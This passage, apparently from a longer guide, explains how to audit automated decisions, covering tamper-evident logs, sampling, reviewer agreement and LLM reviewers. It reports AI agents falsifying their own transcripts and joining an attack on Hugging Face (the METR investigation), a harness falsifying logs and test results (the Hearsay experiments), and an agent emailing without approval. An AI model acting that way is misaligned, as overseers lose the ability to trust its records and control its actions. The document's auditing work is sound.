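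Reproducing a result would be a good test of any published algorithm. A woman who can enter her answers and get the funding level she received can then change one answer and see what difference it makes. If she can't reproduce her result, she may know the general method but be unable to find the mistake in her case.

Assessors who spotted a mistake could not correct it. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that the decision to remove their power to override the tool came before the 2024–25 budget and took effect in November 2025. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes one complaint from the Ombudsman's report, in which a woman with a progressive neurological disease faced a ten- to eleven-month wait despite considerable needs. The assessor in such a case may understand why the result is wrong but still have to apply it.

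The department defended the tool as a consistent and fair way to share limited funds. It cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They are therefore weak evidence about the rules now in force, as a replay on the wrong model version would be.

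The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or count how often they were wrong. Review figures give only a hint of the error rate. Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests for review, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finalised 606. It had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, or 59% of those 224. Most of the other requests had been withdrawn or had no legal standing. The 59% isn't the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, and some may have supplied new information.

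The inputs were also in doubt. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, citing *The Guardian*, reports that the department had not checked whether all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. Publishing the algorithm would let a family trace how an answer affected the funding level, but it would not show them whether a qualified person had recorded the answer correctly.

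Anderson recommended changing the law so that a human decision-maker could replace a result that was clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027 and has promised to publish an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms in the first half of that year.

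## Checking that the records are complete and unaltered

According to the log for claim 20417, a caseworker approved the hold at 14:20 and the agency sent the notice at 16:05. If those entries are right, the hold complied with R3, but a log can be wrong in three ways. It lacks *integrity* if someone changed an entry afterwards, for example by moving an approval from 16:20 to 14:20. It lacks *completeness* if the agency also held claims that never got an entry. It lacks *fidelity* if an entry was false when the software wrote it, for example because a colleague was using caseworker 17's login. Making a log tamper-evident protects only its integrity, although organisations often present such logs as audit trails.

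### Sealing a log

Nian and colleagues grade integrity on four levels. The lowest is an ordinary database table, where an administrator can change a date without leaving a trace. The next is an *append-only* log, which allows new entries but not deletions or reordering. The top two are hash-chained logs and signed logs.

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a piece of data. In a *hash chain*, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. A toy version for the hold that used a 367-day-old payslip multiplies the previous hash (0 for the first entry) by 10, adds the number in the entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder.

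| Entry | Calculation | Hash | Hash if 367 becomes 337 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip age: 367 days | 367 = 3 × 97 + 76 | 76 | 46 |
| Risk score: 84 | 10 × 76 + 84 = 844 = 8 × 97 + 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Approved by caseworker 17 | 10 × 68 + 17 = 697 = 7 × 97 + 18 | 18 | 25 |

If someone changes 367 to 337 to bring the payslip within R1's limit, a reviewer who repeats the calculation gets 46 where the log has 76. To hide the change, the forger has to replace all three hashes, but a computer can do this almost instantly, and the new chain is then consistent.

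A *checkpoint*, a copy of the latest hash sent to the regulator, prevents this. If the agency sent the hash 18 on the day of the hold, the regulator can see that the forged chain ends in 25 instead. The checkpoint also exposes the deletion of the third and last entry, which would otherwise go unnoticed because the remaining two entries form a valid chain. But if the agency sends a checkpoint only once a month, it has up to a month to rewrite new entries.

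The toy rule is not secure, because a payslip age of 270 days also gives 76. A forger could enter 270 without changing any hash. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

A digital *signature* shows that the holder of a particular secret key vouched for an entry. It stops outsiders from forging the agency's log, but the agency can rewrite the log and sign it again. Brömme adds that an outside checkpoint proves only that a record existed by a certain time. An approval that someone invents at 17:00 and seals at 17:01 will pass every check. An organisation could also submit only its harmless records for sealing.

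### Five states of evidence about a firm's emails

Zhao and colleagues constructed a teaching case to show how these problems affect a verdict. A firm's AI agent summarises documents and emails them. Under the firm's policy, before the agent emails an attachment outside the firm, a person must approve a *grant*, a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent writes its own log, an authorisation server records the grants, and a mail gateway records the deliveries. The claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met the policy.

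| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's configuration, which includes an approval step but lets it email any address | The March claim is undecidable, because a configuration doesn't show what the agent sent |
| Three records that agree on one email's recipient and attachment; a person approved the grant four seconds before delivery | This email complied |
| An email to a press address, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no grant in the server's complete log | This email broke the policy, which contradicts the March claim |
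| An email with no grant in the agent's log; the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| A signed, hash-chained agent log that passes its checks and lists three emails; the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The gateway recorded the account but not the program that sent the email. If it had recorded both, the auditor could probably have told whether the agent or a person sent the email.

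Without the press email, the March claim would still lack support until the auditor had matched every other delivery in March to a grant.

### Why a log cannot vouch for its own completeness

Zhao and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only the audited party's records can never conclude that every action complied. They assume that the audited party may omit actions from its records but never invents any. They also assume that an independent writer, such as a gateway run by another team, accurately records whatever passes through it, and that the audited party can't alter those records.

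As with the missing payslip, if the agent sends one forbidden email and leaves it out of its log, the firm's records look exactly as they would if the agent had never sent it. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the agent's log don't help, because they protect only what was logged.

The first assumption is generous to the audited party. If that party also invents entries, its log can support even fewer conclusions. The assumption about the independent writer is harder to meet, since the teams that run the agent and the gateway may have the same boss. Even an independent gateway won't record documents that the agent sends another way, such as through a web form.

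The agent's log is still useful evidence against the firm. In the press email case, it helped show that the agent had sent the message.

### Matching two records in both directions

The benefits agency's log of holds can be checked against an independent record, the bank's list of stopped payments. Suppose the bank lists 2,000 stopped payments, the log has 1,985 holds, and 1,980 appear in both. Then 20 stopped payments are missing from the log, and 5 holds in the log have no matching stopped payment. A reviewer who compared only the totals would think that 15 entries were missing. If the log had contained 20 unmatched holds instead of 5, the totals would have agreed and she would not have noticed any discrepancy.

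Auditors test completeness by tracing entries from the outside record to the log. Tracing from the log to the outside record tests *occurrence*, or whether the logged events happened. The five unmatched entries could be inventions, mistyped reference numbers, or holds that the bank failed to carry out. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs a shared reference number for each payment and details to compare, such as the amount and date.

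The bank's list also misses any new claim that the agency holds by never ordering the first payment, because the bank then has nothing to stop. The reviewer can cover this gap by starting from the claims system. Each of the 40,000 claims should appear as either paid or held, and any that is neither needs an explanation.

### Approving a particular action

The agent wrote the entire entry for the press email, including the recipient, the attachment's hash, and the name of the user who clicked to confirm. No record by anyone else connects the click with that recipient, so although the entry looks complete, it shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account.

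Zhao and colleagues cite a draft internet standard for AI agents, under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The draft's minimum audit fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet the minimum without showing whether the approval covered the email.

For R3, the agency could store each approval, along with the claim number and the hashes of the grounds and the notice, in a system that the hold software can't write to. If someone later changed the notice from "we are checking your income" to "we suspect fraud", its hash would no longer match the one stored with the caseworker's approval.

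Zhao and colleagues defend batch approval partly because people who must confirm every action may start clicking without thinking. Batch approval seems reasonable for several documents going to one recipient, but less so for 300 holds with different grounds. An approval record can't prove that the caseworker understood what she approved, but it can show whether she approved 300 separate holds in four minutes, an average of less than a second each.

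### Experiments with a second record

The software that runs a coding agent, called its *harness*, usually also writes the agent's log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested records kept outside the harness. They made one harness falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. All 28 logs passed the harness's own hash-chain check because the harness had falsified the entries before hashing them. Comparing the logs with a separate log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

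This was their easiest test, since they knew what was false. In a harder one, they fixed the rules for comparing records before the runs and checked each log without seeing the original. They caught 64 of 66 alterations, and the check for invented or changed entries raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. On an earlier set they caught 109 of 115 alterations, but the same check also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. They reduced that to one by extending the list of exemptions, but did so partly after reading the logs, so the result with rules fixed in advance is the better guide.

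The outside log also revealed gaps that nobody had created on purpose. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this and one similar reason, the logs of 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs with one model were missing tool calls, although they looked orderly and complete.

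Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly suspected 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly suspected 42% of the clean ones. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, identified 37%. The models also overestimated the share of their evidence that had support beyond the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points.

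An outside log can record false information from the harness. When a harness reported a failed test as passed to both the model and the log, the outside record of its messages to the model contained the same false result. A separate record of whether each program had succeeded revealed the false report in all 11 runs that included a failed result. Whoever runs the outside log could also alter it, so Dai and colleagues compared it with the model provider's copies of 708 calls, and all of them matched. The experiments covered five harnesses and coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to a benefits agency.

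None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Delay is a weak reason not to keep one. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for the tool Aegis, and 99% of its delays over 1,000 actions were about 23 milliseconds or less. But if the agency runs Aegis and holds the signing key, outsiders still have to trust the agency's own record.

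If a log is lost, little can replace it. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor with the key can work out which agent wrote which passage. In tests with four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the tokens to the right agent. On a separate agent-level measure, with all names removed from the text, it scored only 21% to 25%, which is too low to assign blame, though the other methods scored at most about 4%. The developer also has to build in the signal beforehand, and the signal can't show whether an action followed the policy.

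### When people adjust the records

Staff can also spoil records without any technical attack. Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability Capture*, surveyed 100 practitioners. Of these, 23 reported that employees had resisted or evaded record-keeping, and 16 that their organisation had found problems in its records, such as missing details. Record-keeping also had benefits. 58 respondents had seen it change their organisation, and 50 of them considered the change positive, with some colleagues documenting their work more carefully.

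The paper quotes only one account of people changing records in bulk to meet performance targets and reversing the changes after an audit. Brandes wrote that some respondents described falsified records, but the paper mentions falsification only as something employees may do. The respondents came from an online panel, and most had no more than five years' experience, so the survey can't show how common these practices are.

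A reviewer who compared the database before and after that audit would find no difference. An append-only log would show both rounds of changes, and a checkpoint from before the audit would not match the altered entries that the auditor received. Sealing the records would not protect against employees entering events late or working outside the recorded system.

### Proving facts about a hidden model

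A *commitment* lets an agency prove later which model it had on a given date, without publishing the model. For example, on 1 January the agency hashes the model file together with a long random number and publishes the hash. Nobody can work out the model from the hash, and the agency can't later pass off a different model as the original. In March the agency gives the auditor the file and the random number in confidence, and she repeats the calculation to check that it produces the published hash.

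The random number protects secrets that are easy to guess. If the agency committed to its threshold without one, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matched the commitment. In 2017, Kroll and colleagues proposed using commitments for automated decisions.

With a *zero-knowledge proof*, the agency never has to reveal the model, even to the auditor. She can verify that a statement about the committed model is true without learning anything else. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurer that keeps its claims model secret while an auditor checks the model's accuracy on a dataset she has chosen.

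*ZK-SR117* (2026) tests the method on 32,768 US mortgage applications from 2022, measuring fairness as the difference in approval rates between groups. The test split the data into 32 batches and produced a proof for each in less than four seconds. The combined result was within 0.0029 of the true value. The demonstration covers one type of model and one task. Other work is also at an early stage. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to auditing a financial-risk model, but leaves dataset fairness and resistance to attack for future work.

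The benefits agency could use such a proof to show, without disclosing anyone's nationality, that it held foreign nationals' claims 8.3 percentage points more often than citizens'. People would still have to decide whether frequent moves justify that difference.

A proof can show that software calculated a figure correctly from the data supplied, but the figure can still be misleading if there are problems in the data. In the mortgage test, a special code in the data acted as an extreme value and distorted the fairness figure until someone found it.

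A proof about a test dataset also doesn't show that the agency used the same model on real claims. The agency could commit to a fair model and run another one. To rule this out, it would need to prove that each real score came from the committed model. Even then, caseworkers might treat claimants with the same score differently.

### The records behind METR's investigation

In July 2026, AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an outside account of what the agents did. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

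The investigation had two main sources, both supplied by OpenAI. One was a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a shared message board. The other was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Both the agents and OpenAI were under investigation, yet the agents had written the messages and reasoning, and OpenAI had assembled both datasets. After METR noted that an earlier set of transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI provided a broader one.

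The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. METR found that they had succeeded, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The true share may be higher, because the figure can't include falsification that nobody noticed.

METR could not establish that it had seen everything, and its datasets were missing a small fraction of the relevant messages and activity. The transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The investigators also could not explain why many of the agents under investigation stopped at about the same time early on 12 July. The records are good evidence that roughly 700 agents joined the attack, but they don't rule out the involvement of others.

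OpenAI limited METR's investigation to 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's internal investigation, so readers can't tell from the report whether the behaviour was part of a longer pattern. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

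OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings and that the METR and Redwood assessment informed OpenAI's analysis. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims. Agreement between the report and the assessment is not fully independent confirmation, because OpenAI supplied the data METR used and drew on METR's work.

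Hugging Face had its own logs, which OpenAI did not write. METR does not list them among its main sources. Matching them against the transcripts in both directions would have been a good way to check whether the transcripts missed part of the attack.

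## Reviewing a sample of decisions against the policy

Software can check the dates for R1 and the times for R3 on every claim, but people have to read the files to catch misread payslips and judge the grounds for holds. Reading all 40,000 of the agency's claims at ten minutes each would take more than 6,600 hours, so the reviewer reads a sample.

### Drawing the sample

The reviewer starts by defining the *population*, the set of decisions her conclusion will cover. In this case, it is every claim the agency decided in the quarter. She lists the claims from the claims system and checks the list against the bank's records. If she sampled from the agency's log of holds instead, she could never select a hold that was missing from the log.

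She then divides the population into *strata*, groups that she samples separately. Only 5% of claims are holds, so a simple random sample of 600 claims would contain about 30 holds. Instead, she draws 300 of the 2,000 holds and 300 of the 38,000 payments. She picks the claims within each stratum with a random number generator and saves its seed so that others can repeat the draw. Claims that drew complaints are also worth reading, but she keeps them out of the estimates.

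A random sample of decisions can still be misleading by chance. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tests a procedure that audits randomly chosen fraud decisions and then calculates what share of cases software may decide alone. When the sampling was repeated on one set of transactions, 95% of the calculated shares fell between 33% and 96%. On another set, the range was 81% to 88%.

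### Reading each file twice

People who see an answer first tend to agree with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 online workers label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Some saw a language model's suggested labels. They largely adopted the suggestions and felt more confident than the other workers, but worked no faster. Grading the model against their labels raised its measured performance.

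The agency's reviewers should therefore first see each file as it stood on the day of the decision, without the score, the outcome or the caseworker's grounds. Holds and payments should be mixed together. Each reviewer writes down whether the evidence justified doubt before she opens the rest of the record, which she needs because R3 concerns the approval and R4 the grounds on file. She may then change her answer, but both answers stay on record. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a labelling project that also revealed the model's output only after people had made their own judgment. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes another safeguard, showing people two conflicting outputs so that there is no single suggestion to accept.

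Two people read every file separately. If they disagree, they discuss the wording of the rule, and a third person decides any case they can't settle. The file then gets one of five verdicts for each rule:

- complied
- violated
- undecidable, because a named record is missing
- unclear, because the rule has two readings that give different results
- discretionary, because the policy allows either decision.

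### Agreement, and rules with two right answers

Suppose the two reviewers, A and B, judge whether each of the 300 holds had reasonable grounds under R4.

| | B: reasonable | B: not reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| A: reasonable | 246 | 15 |
| A: not reasonable | 15 | 24 |

They agree on 270 holds, or 90%. But each of them called 87% of the holds reasonable, so they would often have agreed by chance, in 0.87² + 0.13² = 77.4% of cases. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they filled. With observed agreement *pₒ* and chance agreement *pₑ*, it is

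κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.900 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.56.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the reviewers had each called half the holds reasonable, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. Kappa depends heavily on how common each answer is, so the reviewer should publish the table with it.

A low kappa can mean that a rater was careless or that both answers are defensible. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish a *forced choice*, in which a rater must pick one answer, from a *response set*, in which the rater marks every answer they consider reasonable. Two raters may both consider either answer reasonable for the same hold. If one resolves the doubt in favour of the agency and the other in favour of the claimant, their forced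 choices will conflict even though their opinions are the same.

Suppose the reviewers reconsider their 30 disputed holds in this way. They agree that 18 could reasonably have gone either way, and a third person finds that 6 of the remaining 12 had reasonable grounds and 6 did not. The sample then contains 252 holds that complied with R4, 30 that violated it (10%) and 18 discretionary ones.

Some policies grant this discretion in writing. Xiao and Cai describe a test built on a policy for handling traffic spoofing. For medium-risk cases, the policy makes suspension the default but lets the investigator choose a warning. The test's records contain 50 suspensions and 39 warnings for these cases. A scorer that accepts only the recorded decision would mark a system wrong for using discretion that the policy allows. At the agency, a reviewer can still check whether caseworkers used their discretion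 differently for foreign nationals and citizens. Such a difference could breach R2 even if each decision was defensible under R4.

### From 600 files to 40,000 claims

Suppose the same sample gives these results for R1, the limit on the age of income evidence.

| Stratum | Claims | Files read | Violations found | Rate | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | 2,000 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 80 |
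| Payments | 38,000 | 300 | 3 | 1% | 380 |
| All claims | 40,000 | 600 | 15 | 1.15% | 460 |

Dividing the 15 violations by the 600 files gives 2.5%, more than double the correct estimate of 1.15% (460 / 40,000). The 2.5% figure is too high because holds make up half the sample but only a twentieth of the claims. Each hold in the sample represents about 7 claims, and each payment about 127.

These weights also make the total uncertain. At 95% confidence, 3 violations in 300 payments are compatible with a true rate from 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 80 to 1,100 payments. The 12 violations in 300 holds are compatible with about 2.1% to 6.9%, or 40 to 140 holds. A reviewer who mainly wants to estimate the total should read more payments next time, while one who cares most about people whose money was held can keep the present split.

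Now suppose that 18 of the other 288 hold records lack the date of the income evidence. If all 18 complied, the rate in the sampled holds is 12 / 300, or 4%. If none did, it is 30 / 300, or 10%. The estimate for all claims then lies between 460 and 580, or 1.15% and 1.45%. Leaving out the 18 files would give 12 / 282, or 4.3%, but this assumes that files without a date are otherwise like the rest, which may not be true. The range from 4% to 10% reflects only the missing dates, and sampling error widens it to about 2% to 14%.

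The estimate also applies only to the quarter it came from. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* tests a procedure for authorizing automation when error rates change over time. The procedure wrongly authorized automation in up to 99.96% of trials when it assumed constant rates, compared with about 4% when it accounted for the true amount of change.

### When the sample contains no violations

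Suppose the reviewers find no breach of R3 in the 300 holds. The reasoning is the same as for repeated replays. If a share *p* of all holds broke the rule, all 300 would comply with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, and the upper bound is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

A sample of 300 files with no violations is still consistent with a violation rate of up to about 1%, or about 20 of the 2,000 holds. If the rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one violation more than 95% of the time. This upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of files reviewed. The approximation assumes an unlimited population, but the reviewers read 15% of the holds, so an exact calculation gives 18 instead of 20.

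The bound rests on several assumptions:

- The list of holds was complete, and the draw was random.
- The reviewer fixed the sample size beforehand. If she kept drawing new samples until one came out clean, the result would mean very little.
- Every file was decidable. A hold with no recorded approval time doesn't count as a pass.
- The reviewers noticed every violation. If they notice only 80%, the bound rises to about 1.24%, or 25 holds.
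- She drew individual holds. If she picked five days and read every hold from them, she could easily miss the one night on which the software sent the notices early.

Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean files, but the agency has only 2,000 holds. For R3, it makes more sense to have software compare the times on every hold and to use the sample to check that the recorded times are right.

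### Auditing the reference answers

Once the reviewers have settled their verdicts, the agency will probably want to use them as reference answers for testing its next model. The verdicts may contain mistakes, as did the nine benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited. Their audit suggests several checks that take little effort.

One way to check a scorer is to submit the reference answers and see whether they get full marks. In the test whose scorer deleted decimal points, the reference answers scored 92 out of 96 because the scoring formula couldn't accept a correct answer of zero. Another way is to submit a deliberately wrong answer. In a simulated office task, an agent had to tell three managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget covered it. Replies that answered the budget question incorrectly received full marks as long as the totals were right.

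The agency should also check what happens to missing answers. In one question-answering test, the scorer left unanswered questions out of the average. When Xiao and Cai counted them as zero, Gemma 4 31B's score fell from 58.0% to 47.2%. Rerunning the program that produced the reference answers is not a useful check, because the program will repeat its errors.

Reviewers can also look for identical cases with different answers. PolicyGuardBench tests whether a model can tell if a web agent's actions broke a policy. Xiao and Cai found 279 groups of records in which everything visible to the model was the same but the labels conflicted. The stricter version's test set of 11,545 records had 60 such groups. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input can at best match the more common label in each group, so it must disagree with at least 61 labels across the 60 groups. This check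 can't identify which labels are wrong. Some may be mistakes, and in other cases the summary given to the model may have left out a detail that justified the difference.

These counts don't give an error rate for policy benchmarks in general, because Xiao and Cai chose the nine benchmarks deliberately and examined many of the faults only in selected cases. They used language models to help with the reading, and no experts in tax or immigration law checked it. The correction that changed 27 of the 300 tax answers fixed only one fault, so the other 273 may contain different ones. To estimate the error rate of its own reference answers, the agency would have to draw a random sample of them and have new reviewers decide those cases without seeing the old verdicts.

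### Outcomes that nobody observed

A reviewer can check R1 without knowing what happened to the claimant afterwards. But to judge whether a system's predictions were right, she needs the outcomes, and earlier decisions often determine which outcomes anyone sees. Researchers call this the problem of *selective labels*. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where a risk score predicts outcomes but judges' decisions determine which of them can be observed. Medicine has a similar problem called *verification bias*. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that a test's measured accuracy can be biased if only selected patients have their diagnosis confirmed.

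*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never arise. Fraud in a paid claim is hidden, but an agency can find it by investigating a random sample of payments. When a bank refuses a loan, there is no repayment to investigate.

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications and grants 800 loans, and 40 of the borrowers (5%) default. If the bank had lent to everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 4% (40 / 1,000) to 24% (240 / 1,000), depending on how many of the 200 refused applicants would have defaulted. This is the same calculation as for the 18 missing dates.

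The bank could narrow that range by lending to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, which costs money but produces real outcomes. It could compare strict loan officers with lenient ones, if applicants were assigned to them at random. It could also use the records of similar people who got loans to predict whether refused applicants would have repaid. This prediction fails if the officers knew something that isn't in the file, such as what an applicant told them in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers only a range of possible results in that situation, and only for certain measures of error.

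As a last resort, reviewers can ask experts what would have happened under a different decision. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose recovery nobody could observe. It evaluates these patients separately from those with known outcomes and treats the experts' answers as imperfect guesses. A bank that uses such guesses should also evaluate those cases separately from cases with known outcomes.

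### Whether the human review was real

An approval on file satisfies the wording of R3 even if the caseworker never read the case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that a system can have a person in its decision process and still lack effective oversight. Reviewers can use the sample of holds to test this.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) separates four results of a human check: the person catches an error, accepts an error, changes a correct output, or passes an unclear case to someone else. Suppose the agency's model flagged 2,060 claims, and caseworkers approved 2,000 of the flags and refused 60, 50 of them rightly and 10 wrongly. In the sample, 10% of approved holds lacked reasonable grounds, which suggests that about 200 of the 2,000 did. The caseworkers therefore caught 50 of about 250 bad flags, or about 20%. Allowing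 for sampling error, the figure could be from about 15% to 27%.

Without the sample, the agency would know only that its caseworkers refused 3% of flags, which could mean careful review or an excellent model. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a person who never overrides a machine with a measurable error rate is not reviewing. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) observes that a high refusal rate doesn't prove good review either. A caseworker who refused every eighth flag without reading it would have a refusal rate close to the model's true error rate of 12%, so someone has to read the refusals too.

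The time spent on each file is useful mainly for detecting reviews that were too short. If a competent person needs ten minutes to read a file and the median approval took 40 seconds, most of the files were not read properly. A long review time is weaker evidence, since the caseworker may have left the file open while doing something else. Caseworkers' confidence in their reviews is very weak evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but ran only generic checks, which missed defects that produced no visible error.

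The agency can also change its procedure to produce better evidence. Caseworkers could record their own view before they see the score. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this. It also recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with the software as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of the agreements. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests planting known faults among the cases and tracking how many of them people catch. The agency would use invented files for this, so that no real claimant's money was at stake.

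Appeal figures are hard to interpret, although appeals seem to offer an independent check. US health insurers often require *prior authorization*, which is approval of a treatment in advance. The health policy organisation KFF thinks automation partly explains why insurers typically answer within about a day. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers overturned 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older people. The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace. The insurers didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so a reported rate of 0% may mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

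The US health department's inspector general published how often people appealed refusals of nursing-facility care under Medicare Advantage. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026), they appealed 18% of the refusals, and 95% of those appeals ended in approval. Appeals therefore overturned 17% of all refusals. Nobody reconsidered the 82% that weren't appealed, so the share that would have been overturned on appeal is between 17% and 99%.

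According to the AMA's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*, the inspector general took the 95% as a sign that insurers had initially denied some patients necessary care. KFF mentions that insurers may instead give in on appeals because a rejected appeal goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public rating. Some refusals may also have been correct until the doctor sent a missing document.

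A low number of appeals isn't reassuring either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* notes that people may not know how to appeal or may fear the consequences. The benefits agency could send its review team a random sample of holds that nobody appealed and compare the results with those of appeals.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read all 2,000 holds in a day, but whether its verdicts are useful depends on the task. When the criteria were specific, models have agreed with people nearly as well as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had a model and people judge whether a response broke a particular rule, and found a kappa of 0.71 between the model and people, against 0.76 between people. In *HealthAdminBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded an agent's administrative work and agreed with 93.3% of the verdicts of people who hadn't seen its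 grades. The researchers had picked 30 tasks that GPT-5.4 marked as passed and 30 that it marked as failed, so the 93.3% needs reweighting before it can describe all the tasks, just as the agency's pooled 2.5% needed reweighting.

The type of mistake also matters. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports 88.3% agreement between a model and people on whether to accept answers to questions about statutes. The model rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted, but accepted only 3% of those that people rejected. If a model made mistakes at the same rates on the agency's 2,000 holds, it would flag about 464, including 194 of the 200 that lacked reasonable grounds. People could then read only the flagged files. The error rates may well be higher for R4, which is vaguer than a question with an official answer.

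A model's reviews may also be worse if a model drafted the grounds. *BenGER* (2026) compares a model's marks for German legal essays with those of human graders. The model passed a test of whether it could replace a human grader when people wrote the essays, but failed it when language models wrote them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models favour their own writing. The agency should at least avoid using the same model to write and review its summaries.

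Asking several models doesn't necessarily make a review more reliable. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models rated analyses of human rights cases. They agreed with each other much more than three human raters did, but their scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). The human raters barely agreed on how comprehensive the analyses were, so their average was an unreliable standard. Even so, the result shows that models can agree for reasons that human raters don't share. A single model may also give the same response different ratings. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had models rate each response ten times and found that at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one.

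An agency can also choose the wrong reviewing model if people had to give a single answer to ambiguous cases. The final version of Guerdan and colleagues' *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Selecting a model by its agreement with forced single answers led to one that performed up to 31% worse than the model selected using response sets, which include every answer a rater considers defensible. For R4, the agency should therefore compare models against all the verdicts its reviewers considered defensible.

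A model's verdicts can still improve an estimate if people have read a random sample. Suppose the model flags 464 of the 2,000 holds, or 23.2%. In the sample of 300, it flags 70, while the human reviewers find 30 violations. The model overstates the rate in the sample by 40 / 300, or 13.3 percentage points, and subtracting that from 23.2% gives a corrected estimate of 9.9%. This estimate can be more precise than one from the sample alone if the model's verdicts track the human ones closely. The human reviewers need to judge the sample before they see the model's verdicts.

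Models are probably most useful for finding evidence. *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) tested a system that searches an organisation's policies for text addressing each of 1,007 security requirements. The system labels each requirement as fully, partly or not covered, and shows the reviewer the passages it relied on. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 88.5% at one organisation and 82.3% at another, so an agency would need to test such a tool on its own files.

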